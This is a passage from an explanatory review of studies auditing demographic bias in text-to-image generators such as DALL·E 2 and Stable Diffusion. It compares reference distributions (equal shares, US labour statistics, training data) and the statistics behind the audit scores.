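*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even larger set of 47,040 prompts. They cover 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation, such as husband and wife, and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics, such as rich and poor. Some prompts are neutral, while others specify sex, race or age to test whether the model follows the instruction. The researchers tested eight models, with eight images per prompt.

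Luo and colleagues cite DALL-Eval as a model for their score on neutral prompts, but they replace equal shares with the world population for general prompts and US labour statistics for occupations. They describe these references as practical proxies, not universal fairness targets. For general prompts, using the world population instead of equal shares matters much more for race and age than for sex.

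The score is S = ½ · (cos θ + 1), where θ is the angle between the list of shares in the images and the list in the reference. A perfect match scores 100%. The eight models scored between 82.4% and 89.3%, but these results are weaker than they appear. Shares can't be negative, so the score can't fall below 50%, and in practice it stays much higher. If the reference is half women and half men, a model that draws only men still scores 85.4%, and one that draws 70% men scores 96.4%. The published totals also average over race and age, so they can't be converted directly into shares of women, but a gap of a few points can correspond to a large difference in the images.

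The raw shares are easier to interpret. Luo and colleagues report them for "an attractive person" in five of the models. Depending on the model, 65% to 90% of the people were women, 79% to 100% were White, and at least 99% were young.

Luo and colleagues also tried to separate a general preference for one group from a stereotype. They call it "ignorance" when a model draws too many White people for both "a rich person" and "a poor person", and "discrimination" when it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". On a scale from 0 (all ignorance) to 100 (all discrimination), every model scored between 62 and 66. They conclude that a shortage of training images of some groups can't be the whole explanation, because a shortage alone should make those groups rare in the images for both prompts.

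Adding racial terms to prompts to correct a racial skew can create a gender skew. When Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, for "tennis player", 51% of the players were women. The share fell to 40% when they specified a Black player and to 22% when they specified a South Asian player.

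## Naik and Nushi's audit: scoring against workforce statistics

Labour statistics give each occupation its own standard, so a generator that depicts most nurses as women can still score well. Naik and Nushi, two Microsoft researchers, audited DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion in 2023, comparing the images with 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and 2020 Google Image Search results. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the difficulties with the reference distribution remain.

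Naik and Nushi took most of their occupations from an earlier study of image search. For each one, they kept the first 50 images in which software detected a person. Three crowd workers labelled each image, choosing among two genders, seven racial categories and four age groups. Before labelling, the workers saw 37 example photographs with the correct answers. The paper's occupation counts are inconsistent, with 44 remaining after filtering, 43 in the gender results and 42 in the published list. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

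### Gender

DALL·E 2 generated almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, while Stable Diffusion generated almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. Women's share of the images was within 5 percentage points of their share in the labour statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2 and 7 with Stable Diffusion. Smith and colleagues later attribute the figure of 8 to text-to-image models in general, but it applies only to DALL·E 2.

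Fifty images are a small sample for such a narrow band. If women hold half the jobs in an occupation and a generator has a 50% chance of drawing a woman in each image, their share of 50 images will fall within 5 points of 50% only 52% of the time. That rises to 62% for an occupation with 20% women and 77% for one with 10%. Even a generator that matched the workforce would fall within the band for only about two-thirds of the occupations, assuming that women's shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Eight is far below that, so sampling noise can't explain the result.

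Women's shares in the images nevertheless correlated strongly with the labour statistics, at 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. A high correlation means that the generators put the jobs in roughly the right order, but the shares themselves can be badly wrong. Imagine a generator that draws only men for every male-majority job and only women for every female-majority job. Let x be women's share of a job, again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let y be their share of the images, which is always 0 or 1. The covariance of x and y is 1/8, and their standard deviations are 1/√12 and 1/2, so the correlation is

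r = (1/8) / (1/√12 · 1/2) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

This imaginary generator follows stereotypes completely and misses the true share by 25 percentage points on average, yet it has the same correlation as Stable Diffusion.

Some gaps did not exaggerate a stereotype. Stable Diffusion generated too many women as pilots and police officers, perhaps because it tended to generate women in general. The prompt "person" produced women in 66% of its images, compared with 30% for DALL·E 2. Both models generated too few women as technical writers, but that shortfall would be 18 percentage points smaller if the same images were compared with the 2025 labour statistics instead of the 2022 ones.

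For jobs such as chief executive, Naik and Nushi found that the generators matched the workforce less closely than Google Image Search did. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from about 8,000 portraits covering 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US database of job descriptions. Women appeared in 23% of images from Midjourney, 35% from a version of Stable Diffusion and 42% from DALL·E 2, compared with 44.5% from Google Images. Women made up 46.8% of US workers.

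The comparison with Google is more reliable because the researchers searched for the same job titles. The 46.8% figure is weighted by number of workers, so nursing affects it far more than a rare speciality does. The image averages give every title equal weight, so a generator could match the workforce statistics for every occupation and still have an average other than 46.8%.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found even more extreme results for ten occupations. They generated 100 Stable Diffusion images of each and compared them with 2021 labour statistics. All the flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers were women, and 99% of the software developers were White, compared with 56% in the workforce. They labelled the images using CLIP, the network Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts.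 Each image was assigned the race (White, Black or Asian) and gender whose average face representation in CLIP was closest to the image's own, so the results partly reflect how CLIP sorts faces.

One of Bianchi and colleagues' findings reverses the workforce pattern instead of exaggerating it. White people make up a larger share of US cooks than of US chefs, but most of the generated cooks were non-White and most of the generated chefs were White. The researchers connect this to prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

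Bianchi and colleagues also looked at DALL·E's pictures of occupations and saw a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which they credit to OpenAI's safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with Naik and Nushi's results for DALL·E 2. Bianchi and colleagues judged examples rather than counting a large sample. Naik and Nushi used OpenAI's API, so the two teams may have tested different systems built around the same model.

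Later generators still skewed towards men in technical jobs. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, tested DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1 on science and engineering occupations in English and German. Naming both the male and female forms of the job title in the German prompt reduced the over-representation of men but did not eliminate it. In a small test by Gupta and Brown, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew 4 women among 20 programmers. This 20% share is close to the workforce share of 22%, but with only 20 images the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

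### Race

DALL·E 2 produced no images of Black people for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion produced none for 37%. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these absences. Black people made up 12.6% of US workers in the figures Zhou and colleagues used, and a generator that depicted them at that rate would leave them out of a set of 50 images only about 0.1% of the time (0.874⁵⁰).

The racial mix in the images was also only weakly related to the racial mix of workers in each job. For White people, the correlation with the labour statistics was 0.18 for DALL·E 2 and 0.20 for Stable Diffusion. For Black people, it was 0.30 and 0.51.

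Naik and Nushi report that White people appeared more than 50% less often in both models' images of housekeepers and childcare workers than in the labour statistics for those jobs. Part of this gap may come from mismatched categories. In the labour statistics, Hispanic people may be of any race (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), so the "White" figure includes many of them, whereas Naik and Nushi's crowd workers had to choose between "White" and "Latino".

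Suppose that 50 of 100 workers in a job are White and not Hispanic, 40 are White and Hispanic, and 10 are Black. The official share of White workers would be 90%. If a generator reproduced this group exactly and the labellers marked the 40 White Hispanic people as Latino, the audit would find 50% White people. The 40-point gap would come entirely from the difference between the official categories and the labellers' categories.

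### Naming the group in the prompt

Naik and Nushi also tested whether users could correct the skew by naming a group in the prompt, as in "a female doctor". They generated 250 images for each prompt and labelled them with a classifier. DALL·E 2's images mostly matched the prompt, although 5% of those for prompts such as "male primary school teacher" showed women. Stable Diffusion was much less reliable. Women appeared in 60% of its images of "a male administrative assistant" and 53% of those of "a male receptionist", and 24% of its images of "a female police officer" showed men.

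The added words also had side effects. When Naik and Nushi asked DALL·E 2 for a "female announcer", most of the women looked East Asian. The images also had a higher Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real photographs. The female announcers scored 237 and the male announcers 164, where lower is better. For most occupations, images were closest to real photographs when the prompt named the gender that the model already produced more often. A corrected prompt can therefore fix the number of women but give users worse pictures of them. Low variety within a set also raises the distance, and Naik and Nushi think this was a main cause of the higher scores.

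### Age

Naik and Nushi divided age into four bands: children, adults aged 18–40, adults aged 40–60 and adults over 60. The crowd workers judged age from the images, and an automatic classifier agreed well with them on the two middle bands, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. The models generated too few children and people over 60 to check those bands, so the classifier's accuracy on older faces remained unknown.

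| Dominant age group | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | Administrative assistants, customer service representatives, receptionists, electricians, nurses (at least 96%) | Bartenders, programmers, telemarketers, electricians (at least 98%) |
| 40–60 | Chief executives, truck drivers (at least 78%) | Chief executives, custodians, clergy (at least 60%) |
| Over 60 | Clergy, tax collectors (no figure given) | Bus drivers (no figure given) |

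*Age results from Naik and Nushi for neutral prompts. The percentages are the minimum share of images in that age group.*

The results for truck drivers and tax collectors need caution, because Naik and Nushi name both among the prompts they excluded.

Naik and Nushi don't report how these ages differ from those of the workforce. A 2025 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics allows a rough comparison, although its age bands break at 35 and 45 rather than 40. About 57% of US workers were under 45, so less than 57% were aged 18–40. Images in which 96% of people are in that age range therefore show a much younger group than the workforce as a whole, although some occupations do have younger workers than others.

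The closest group to chief executives in the table is everyone in management, business and finance. About 68% of that group were between 35 and 64, while at least 78% of DALL·E 2's chief executives fell in the narrower range of 40–60. Real chief executives are probably older than other managers, but DALL·E 2 probably still made their ages too uniform.

Comparing average ages would not reveal this problem. Data USA's *Janitors & building cleaners* gives an average age of 45.6 for people in that job in 2024, which fits Stable Diffusion's mostly middle-aged custodians. But a set of images split evenly between 25-year-olds and 66-year-olds would have almost the same average.

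Zhou and colleagues estimated ages with Face++, a commercial face-analysis program, and found that women looked younger than men in the images from all three generators. The women also smiled more, while the men looked more neutral or angry. These results depend on the software, which could underestimate women's ages.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) could partly avoid this problem because some of their pictures showed celebrities with known dates of birth. Their paper, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, is the study of 1.4 million images and videos that Walsh describes. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps aren't necessarily distortions, because the entertainment industry may really favour younger women.

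The evidence on ordinary jobs is more relevant to a workforce reference. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear age difference between women and men in the US workforce from 2009 onwards. They couldn't obtain census data that combined age and gender for each occupation, so they matched 867 job categories from Google Images to broader industries. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the men looked older in Google Images. In their experiment, people searched for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of someone in each job. For the same occupation, those who had chosen a picture of a woman gave an estimate 5.46 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man.

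An auditor who checks gender and age separately can miss such a gap. Suppose that half the workers in a job are women, half are under 40, and the two are unrelated. If half the images show women, all under 40, and the other half show men, all 40 or older, both separate checks give a total variation distance of 0. Across the four combinations of gender and age, the distance is 0.5, so half the images would have to change to match the workforce.

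### Matching a prompt to a job title

An auditor who looks up "cleaner" in US labour statistics has to choose between janitors, maids and an average of the two. The table shows how this choice affects one result from Gupta and Brown, who found that 20% of the cleaners generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were women.

| Reference for "cleaner" | Women in the reference | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors, Gupta and Brown | 29% | −9 points |
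| Janitors, Data USA | 34.5% | −14.5 points |
| Both jobs combined, Gupta and Brown | 46% | −26 points |
| Both jobs combined, from Data USA's counts | 49.5% | −29.5 points |
| Maids, Data USA | 84.5% | −64.5 points |
| Maids, Gupta and Brown | 89% | −69 points |

The figures for maids in 2024 come from Data USA's *Maids & housekeeping cleaners*. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew too few women in all six comparisons, but the largest gap is more than seven times the smallest. The combined figure also doesn't match the share of women in either job. If a generator drew 46% women, with all the women in hotel rooms and all the men in office corridors, it would match the combined figure but get the share of women wrong in both jobs.

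"Scientist" has the same problem. Gupta and Brown used a figure of 48% women for life, physical and social scientists together, but women make up about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. Their models produced images of women 1% to 18% of the time. The 18% figure is 30 points below the combined share but close to the share for physicists. "Babysitter" has no official category, so they used childcare workers, 94% of whom are women. That category includes nursery staff, whose job is quite different from that of a teenager who looks after a neighbour's children.

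An auditor scoring images of construction workers could use workforce statistics for either the occupation or the industry. Women held 4.3% of US jobs in construction and extraction occupations in 2025, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research report *Numbers Matter* (2026). Their share of the construction industry was higher, at 11.3%, because that figure includes office staff. Someone who asks for "a construction worker" probably wants a person on a building site, so the occupation is the better match.

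Auditors can avoid some of these problems by choosing narrower prompts. Naik and Nushi used "custodian" and "housekeeper" instead of "cleaner", and "biologist" and "chemist" instead of "scientist". But such an audit doesn't test the broader words that many people type. When a broad title is necessary, reporting the gap for each plausible occupation is more informative than reporting the average gap.

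The year of the workforce statistics also matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, and it warns that its 2025 averages aren't strictly comparable with those for other years. Small changes from 2024 to 2025 are therefore a poor reason to revise a conclusion about whether images are skewed.

### The case for the workforce, and the objection

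Gupta and Brown recommend labour statistics because scoring images against an even gender split can hide large departures from reality. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew women in 55% of its pictures of teachers, which is 5 points from an even split but 19 points below women's 74% share of the job. A generator that drew more male teachers would score better against an even split, even though it would be less accurate.

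Labour statistics also help to distinguish generators that reflect an existing imbalance from those that add to it, which a comparison with equal shares doesn't do. A generator whose nurses are 87% women reflects the imbalance that already exists, while one whose nurses are all women adds to it. Naik and Nushi use the workforce mainly to test for added imbalance, since a generator that matches it doesn't spread bias any further.

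The main objection is that labour statistics partly reflect past exclusion. They count everyone who now holds a job, including people who entered it decades ago, when women and Black people had far less access to many professions. A generator that matches these figures will reproduce the effects of that exclusion. Zhou and colleagues use labour statistics themselves but raise the same objection, and they want generators to "aspire to shape a better future".

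More data can't settle this disagreement. Labour statistics show how many programmers are women, but not how much of the shortfall comes from discrimination and how much from people's own preferences. Who should appear in a picture depends more on what the picture is for, so even a complete explanation of the shortfall wouldn't determine it.

A compromise is to treat the workforce share as a minimum for whichever group is under-represented in a job. Under this rule, a generator that showed women in 40% of its images of programmers would pass, although it would be about 20 points off if the workforce share were the target. The rule still requires a choice of country. Naik and Nushi acknowledge that their figures describe only the United States, and a user elsewhere may have no reason to want American proportions.

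### From a target to a verdict

Smith and colleagues distinguish two ways of using any reference distribution. In what they call target fairness, researchers name an ideal distribution and measure the distance to it. In threshold fairness, researchers also state how large a distance is acceptable, so the result can pass or fail. Smith and colleagues consider target fairness adequate for exploring a model or comparing several. They expect threshold fairness when a developer claims that a product is fair or ready for release, preferably with a tolerance fixed in advance and an allowance for sampling and labelling errors.

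Smith and colleagues classify Naik and Nushi's audit as target fairness in one part of their survey and as threshold fairness in another, and it falls between the two. Naik and Nushi count the occupations within 5 points of the workforce statistics, which looks like a tolerance. But they don't call the other occupations failures, and they reject the idea that matching the workforce would make a model fair.

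An auditor could turn the band into a test by comparing it with the confidence interval. A generator would pass if the whole interval lay inside the band and fail if the whole interval lay outside. If the interval lay only partly inside, the result would be undecided. In the invented cases below, women hold half the jobs and the tolerance is 5 points, so the band runs from 45% to 55%.

| Images | Women in the images | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
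|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 9% to 31% | Fail |
| 50 | 50% | 36% to 64% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 49% | 46% to 52% | Pass |

A sample of 50 images can show that a generator fails this test, but even a perfect result isn't enough for a pass. That would take at least 385 images of each such occupation. Naik and Nushi's sample was large enough to show that female programmers were missing from DALL·E 2's images, but too small to confirm that a generator drew the right number.

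A tolerance of 5 points is also far too wide for jobs that few women hold. Women made up only about 3% of US plumbers in 2025, according to IWPR, so a generator that never drew a female plumber would pass. Naik and Nushi's list includes plumbers and electricians, and some of the eight occupations that DALL·E 2 got "right" may be jobs like these. An auditor could instead require women's share of the images to be at least half their share of the job. For plumbers, that would mean distinguishing 3% from 1.5%, which takes about 500 images, ten times as many as Naik and Nushi used.

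## Stable Bias: comparing prompts with one another without labelling faces

An audit against equal shares or workforce statistics needs labels for the people in the images and a reference distribution to compare them with. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to do without the labels and compared occupations with one another before turning to labour statistics. They tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2, and DALL·E 2. The preprint from March 2023 covers 150 occupations, while the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year covers 146 and groups the images differently.

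Luccioni and colleagues object to labelling generated faces because they regard gender and ethnicity as something people identify with, and a generated face can't identify with anything. Treating the labels as records of what viewers perceive answers this objection. But the researchers also think fixed lists of categories do harm when later systems learn from them, and this second objection applies to perceived labels too.

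### From pictures to clusters

The researchers generated two sets of images. For the first, they used prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", combining 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender, including prompts that left one or both unspecified. Each of the three systems generated ten images for each of the 68 combinations, giving 2,040 "identity" images. The second set showed occupations, and each system generated 210 images per occupation.

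Luccioni and colleagues then turned every image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists. They used BLIP, the predecessor of the question-answering model in DALL-Eval. They asked it what word best described the person's appearance, but kept the model's internal numbers instead of its answer. The question made the numbers depend more on the person and less on the background.

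Next, a clustering program sorted the identity images into clusters of nearby points. It started with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the spread within clusters. The published version has 24 clusters, while most of the preprint's results use 12. Stable Bias then assigned each occupation image to the cluster with the nearest centre.

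In an invented example with only two numbers per image, identity images for "woman" are at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and one for "non-binary person" is at (3, 3). Images for "man" are at (8, 8) and (9, 7), and one for "person" is at (7, 9). The program finds two clusters, A with its centre at (2, 2) and B with its centre at (8, 8). Four images of each occupation then fall into these clusters:

| Occupation | Embeddings | In A | In B | Entropy |
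|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | (7, 7), (8, 9), (9, 8), (8, 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Social worker | (1, 1), (2, 3), (6, 3), (7, 8) | 3 | 1 | 0.81 |

The last column is the diversity measure that Luccioni and colleagues used. If p(k) is the share of images in cluster k,

H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

Entropy is 0 when all the images are in one cluster and highest when every cluster has the same share. The example shows a clear difference between the two occupations without anyone labelling a face. But cluster A doesn't simply mean "women", because it also contains an image of a non-binary person. The social worker at (6, 3) is far from both centres but still counts fully towards A.

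### What the comparison found

| System | Entropy, identity images | Entropy, occupation images | Occupation images in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 3.43 | 1.86 | 58% |
| DALL·E 2 | 3.35 | 1.36 | 74% |

*Results from the preprint by Luccioni and colleagues with 12 clusters, for which the maximum entropy is log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58.*

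All three systems produced varied people when prompts asked for them, but much less variety when prompts named an occupation. An entropy of 1.36 is equivalent to using only 2.6 clusters equally (2^1.36), compared with 4.9 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The researchers could access DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's API, so its result describes the whole system and not just the model.

The largest cluster shows what the systems drew by default. Of its identity images, 56% came from prompts for a man, 42% from prompts for a "person", and none from prompts for a woman. Most of these prompts specified a White person or no ethnicity. The cluster contained 98% of DALL·E 2's images of CEOs but only 60% of its images of social workers. It contained just 9% of Stable Diffusion v1.4's images of social workers, while 20% were in a cluster whose identity images came mostly from prompts for Black or multiracial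 people, usually women.

These figures include images from non-neutral prompts. In the preprint, only 10 of the 210 images per occupation came from prompts with the plain job title. The other 200 came from prompts that added one of 20 adjectives, as in "compassionate CEO". The adjectives affected the results, with clusters associated with men containing 54% of the "compassionate" images and 78% of the "unreasonable" ones. The published version describes the 210 images as coming from the plain prompt, but its caption results are identical to the preprint's, so it probably uses the same mixture.

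Luccioni and colleagues also ran a captioning program on the images, which reintroduced gender labels. About 98% of the captions contained a gendered word, and none used "non-binary". Among the gendered captions, women's share was 38% for Stable Diffusion v1.4, 33% for v2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, compared with an average of 47% in the labour statistics for these occupations.

In the published version, Luccioni and colleagues compared the clusters with labour statistics. They ranked the occupations by women's share of the workforce, divided them into fifths, and counted the images in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. They did the same for Black workers, using clusters where "Black" was one of the four most common ethnicity terms.

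| Fifth of occupations | Women in workforce | "Woman" clusters, SD v1.4 | "Woman" clusters, DALL·E 2 | Black people in workforce | "Black" clusters, SD v1.4 | "Black" clusters, DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 21.6% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 5.3% |
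| Highest | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 4.5% |

Stable Diffusion v1.4 came close to the workforce's share of women in occupations where nearly all workers are men or nearly all are women, and fell short of it in the occupations in between. The comparison is rough, because the share of images in "woman" clusters isn't the share of women. Even a generator that matched the workforce exactly could differ from it by several points on this measure. A difference of that size can hardly explain DALL·E 2's 41-point shortfall in the middle fifth.

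### Is there really no reference?

The images alone show that DALL·E 2 drew CEOs and social workers differently, but calling the difference a problem requires a further assumption. In the preprint, Luccioni and colleagues explicitly assume that the images should be diverse overall and that changing the occupation shouldn't change the mix of people. A generator that matched the workforce would violate the second assumption, because by their figures women are 29% of US chief executives and 84% of social workers. Someone who prefers a workforce reference would object only to the size or direction of the difference.

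Comparing occupations with one another also misses any skew that they all share. If a generator drew only White men, the comparison would show no difference between occupations. DALL·E 2 showed little difference for Black people, with between 3.4% and 5.3% of its images in the "Black" clusters in each of the five groups of occupations. But comparing its images with labour statistics shows a gap of almost 18 points in the highest fifth.

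The rule about overall diversity would catch this, but the entropy score has a reference distribution built in. With K clusters, it can be rewritten as

H = log₂ K − D(P‖U)

where P is the distribution of the images over the clusters, U gives every cluster an equal share, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P is from U. The most diverse result is therefore an equal-shares reference applied to clusters instead of labelled groups.

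The choice of identity prompts affects which clusters exist. Four of the 17 ethnicity options were terms for Native American people, and at least 98% of the images in two of the 12 clusters came from prompts with those terms. A generator with a perfect entropy score would put a sixth of its images of accountants in these two clusters, far more than the Native American share of the population in any US census.

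The clusters also reflect the generators' stereotypes. Luccioni and colleagues found that the Native American images formed separate clusters partly because the systems depicted these people so stereotypically, often in headdresses. A Native American accountant in an ordinary suit might well be assigned to another cluster and so be left out of the audit's count of Native American people. The same problem affects "non-binary", since the cluster reflects whatever the systems drew for that word.

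Clusters can show variety that a single ethnicity label would hide. For example, images from prompts such as "Latinx woman" ended up in several clusters with different skin tones and hair. The method can also pick up combinations of gender and ethnicity without a separate count for each.

### MineTheGap: comparing images with sentences

Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, replaced the clusters with sentences. A language model writes variations on a prompt, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". CLIP, which can embed text and images in the same space, then measures how similar each sentence is to each generated image. If S_ij is the similarity between sentence i and image j, the score is

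score = ½ · [Q(max_j S_ij) + Q(max_i S_ij)] / mean(S)

The first term finds the best-matching image for each sentence, and the second finds the best-matching sentence for each image. Q selects a low value from each list of best matches. A low score means more bias, because some sentences have no matching image or some images have no matching sentence.

Suppose there are two sentences, "a female nurse" and "a male nurse", and two images. A sentence and image that match have a similarity of 0.30, those that don't have a similarity of 0.24, and Q takes the minimum. If both images show women, the sentences' best matches are 0.30 and 0.24, and each image's best match is 0.30. The score is ½ · (0.24 + 0.30) / 0.27 = 1.00. If one image shows a woman and the other a man, every best match is 0.30, and the score rises to 0.30 / 0.27 ≈ 1.11.

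Cohen and colleagues used the score to search for biased prompts automatically. In each round, the program kept the five lowest-scoring prompts out of 15, had a language model rewrite each of them twice, and added five new ones. The search detects any lack of variety, so it also found prompts for which a generator always put a dog on grass.

To check the score, they ranked 40 occupations by the bias it measured in Stable Diffusion v1.4 images, and again by the size of each occupation's gender majority in the US workforce. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. With two other embedding networks in place of CLIP, it was 0.63 and 0.62. The ranking from Stable Bias reached 0.68, but that small difference doesn't show the new score is better. With only 40 occupations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, and the Stable Bias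 ranking pooled images from all three systems. The 40 occupations were the 20 most and 20 least diverse in the Stable Bias preprint, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation.

The workforce ranking does not depend on which gender is in the majority. Hairdressers, 92.4% of whom are women, rank between groundskeepers and carpet installers, so a generator that drew only male hairdressers could fit the ranking just as well.

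MineTheGap uses a list of sentences as its reference distribution, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that writes them may be biased. For the occupation test, they specified combinations of gender and race. But when the model wrote 15 variations on "a photo of a doctor" freely, one mentioned a man, one mentioned a woman, and none mentioned race. The rest described things like the clinic or the stethoscope. In the main experiments, Q was the fourth-lowest of 15 values, so a set of images that matched every sentence except "a female doctor" would score only slightly worse than one that matched them all.

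### Stronger guidance, less variety

Cohen and colleagues also tested the guidance scale, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = with prompt + w · (with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose that, without guidance, a model would draw men in 70% of images for "lawyer" and 50% of images with no prompt. If guidance of strength w simply reweighted these two distributions, the share of men would be proportional to 0.7 · (0.7/0.5)^w and the share of women to 0.3 · (0.3/0.5)^w. Men would appear in 70% of images at w = 0, 84% at w = 1 and 97% at w = 3. Real generators follow this formula only approximately, but guidance can similarly exaggerate whatever the word "lawyer" changes. If the model also drew men in 70% of images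 with no prompt, guidance would not change their share.

Cohen and colleagues tested three Stable Diffusion models on 45 random prompts and found that stronger guidance produced scores that indicated more bias. They had expected this and treated it as a check on the score. The result isn't direct evidence about gender, because the prompts weren't limited to people and the score counts any loss of variety.

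Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, provide more direct evidence from labelled images. They trained a small model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The model's images followed this pattern less often than the training images when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. They didn't vary guidance in Stable Diffusion, but the share of men among the lawyers it generated ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% as they changed the number of denoising steps.

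The measured effect of guidance on occupations also depends on the range of settings an auditor tests. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured women's share for 33 occupations at five guidance settings and found that the bias from guidance arises mainly at the lower ones. An auditor who tests only strong guidance could therefore miss most of the change, and two audits of the same model can produce different results only because they used different settings.

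## Stable Diffusion and its training images: scoring against the data

An audit can show that a generator draws few female engineers without revealing whether the cause is the model or its training images. To find out, an auditor has to use the training images as the reference distribution. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. At first, both models seemed to amplify the gender imbalances in their training data considerably. Most of this apparent amplification disappeared when the researchers compared the generated images with training images whose captions resembled the prompts. Both models are now obsolete, but few newer generators have training data that outsiders can search.

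### Measuring amplification

The two models learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to captioned images on the web, using the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions. Seshadri and colleagues searched the captions for 62 occupations and took a random sample of 500 training images for each. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]"
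- "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work"

This makes 124,000 images per model. The researchers kept images with a single face and used CLIP to label the person's gender, discarding any image where CLIP's confidence was below 90%. In a check of 200 images, CLIP's label matched the majority label from seven human labellers 98% of the time.

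For each occupation and prompt, they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive result means that the generated images are more lopsided than the training images. The 50 isn't a target. A model that copied its data exactly would score 0, however lopsided the data.

The paper illustrates this with simplified numbers for engineers. If women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. In the full results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and 2.6% of those generated with the first prompt, so amplification was 18 points.

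### Captions that mention gender

Amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But 59.5% of the captions revealed gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, whereas a neutral prompt leaves gender out.

Captions also tend to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics in the training images but only 30% of the male ones. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics overall, so 1,000 such images would divide roughly like this:

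| Caption | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions gender | 120 | 247 | 33% |
| Doesn't mention gender | 56 | 577 | 9% |
| All captions | 176 | 824 | 17.6% |

A model learns which images go with which captions. For a prompt that includes "mechanic" but no gender, the most relevant training images are those in the second row, where only 9% of the mechanics are women. A model that had learned these pairings perfectly would generate about 9% women, and an auditor who compared its images with all the training images would wrongly conclude that it had exaggerated the imbalance. In the engineer illustration, women make up 10% of both the generated images and the training images whose captions don't mention gender, so amplification falls from 15 points to 0.

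The "paradox" in the paper's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

Captions and prompts differ in more than gender. Training captions with the word "president" included the heads of a business association and a cricket board, but the model mostly drew national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompts, as measured by sentence embeddings. This raised the average similarity between captions and prompts from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

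| Training images used as the reference | SD 1.4, all prompts | SD 1.5, all prompts | SD 1.4, "face" prompt | SD 1.4, "portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

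*Average amplification in percentage points, from Seshadri and colleagues.*

The rows use the same generated images and differ only in the reference. With the strictest reference, amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is about a third of the original figure.

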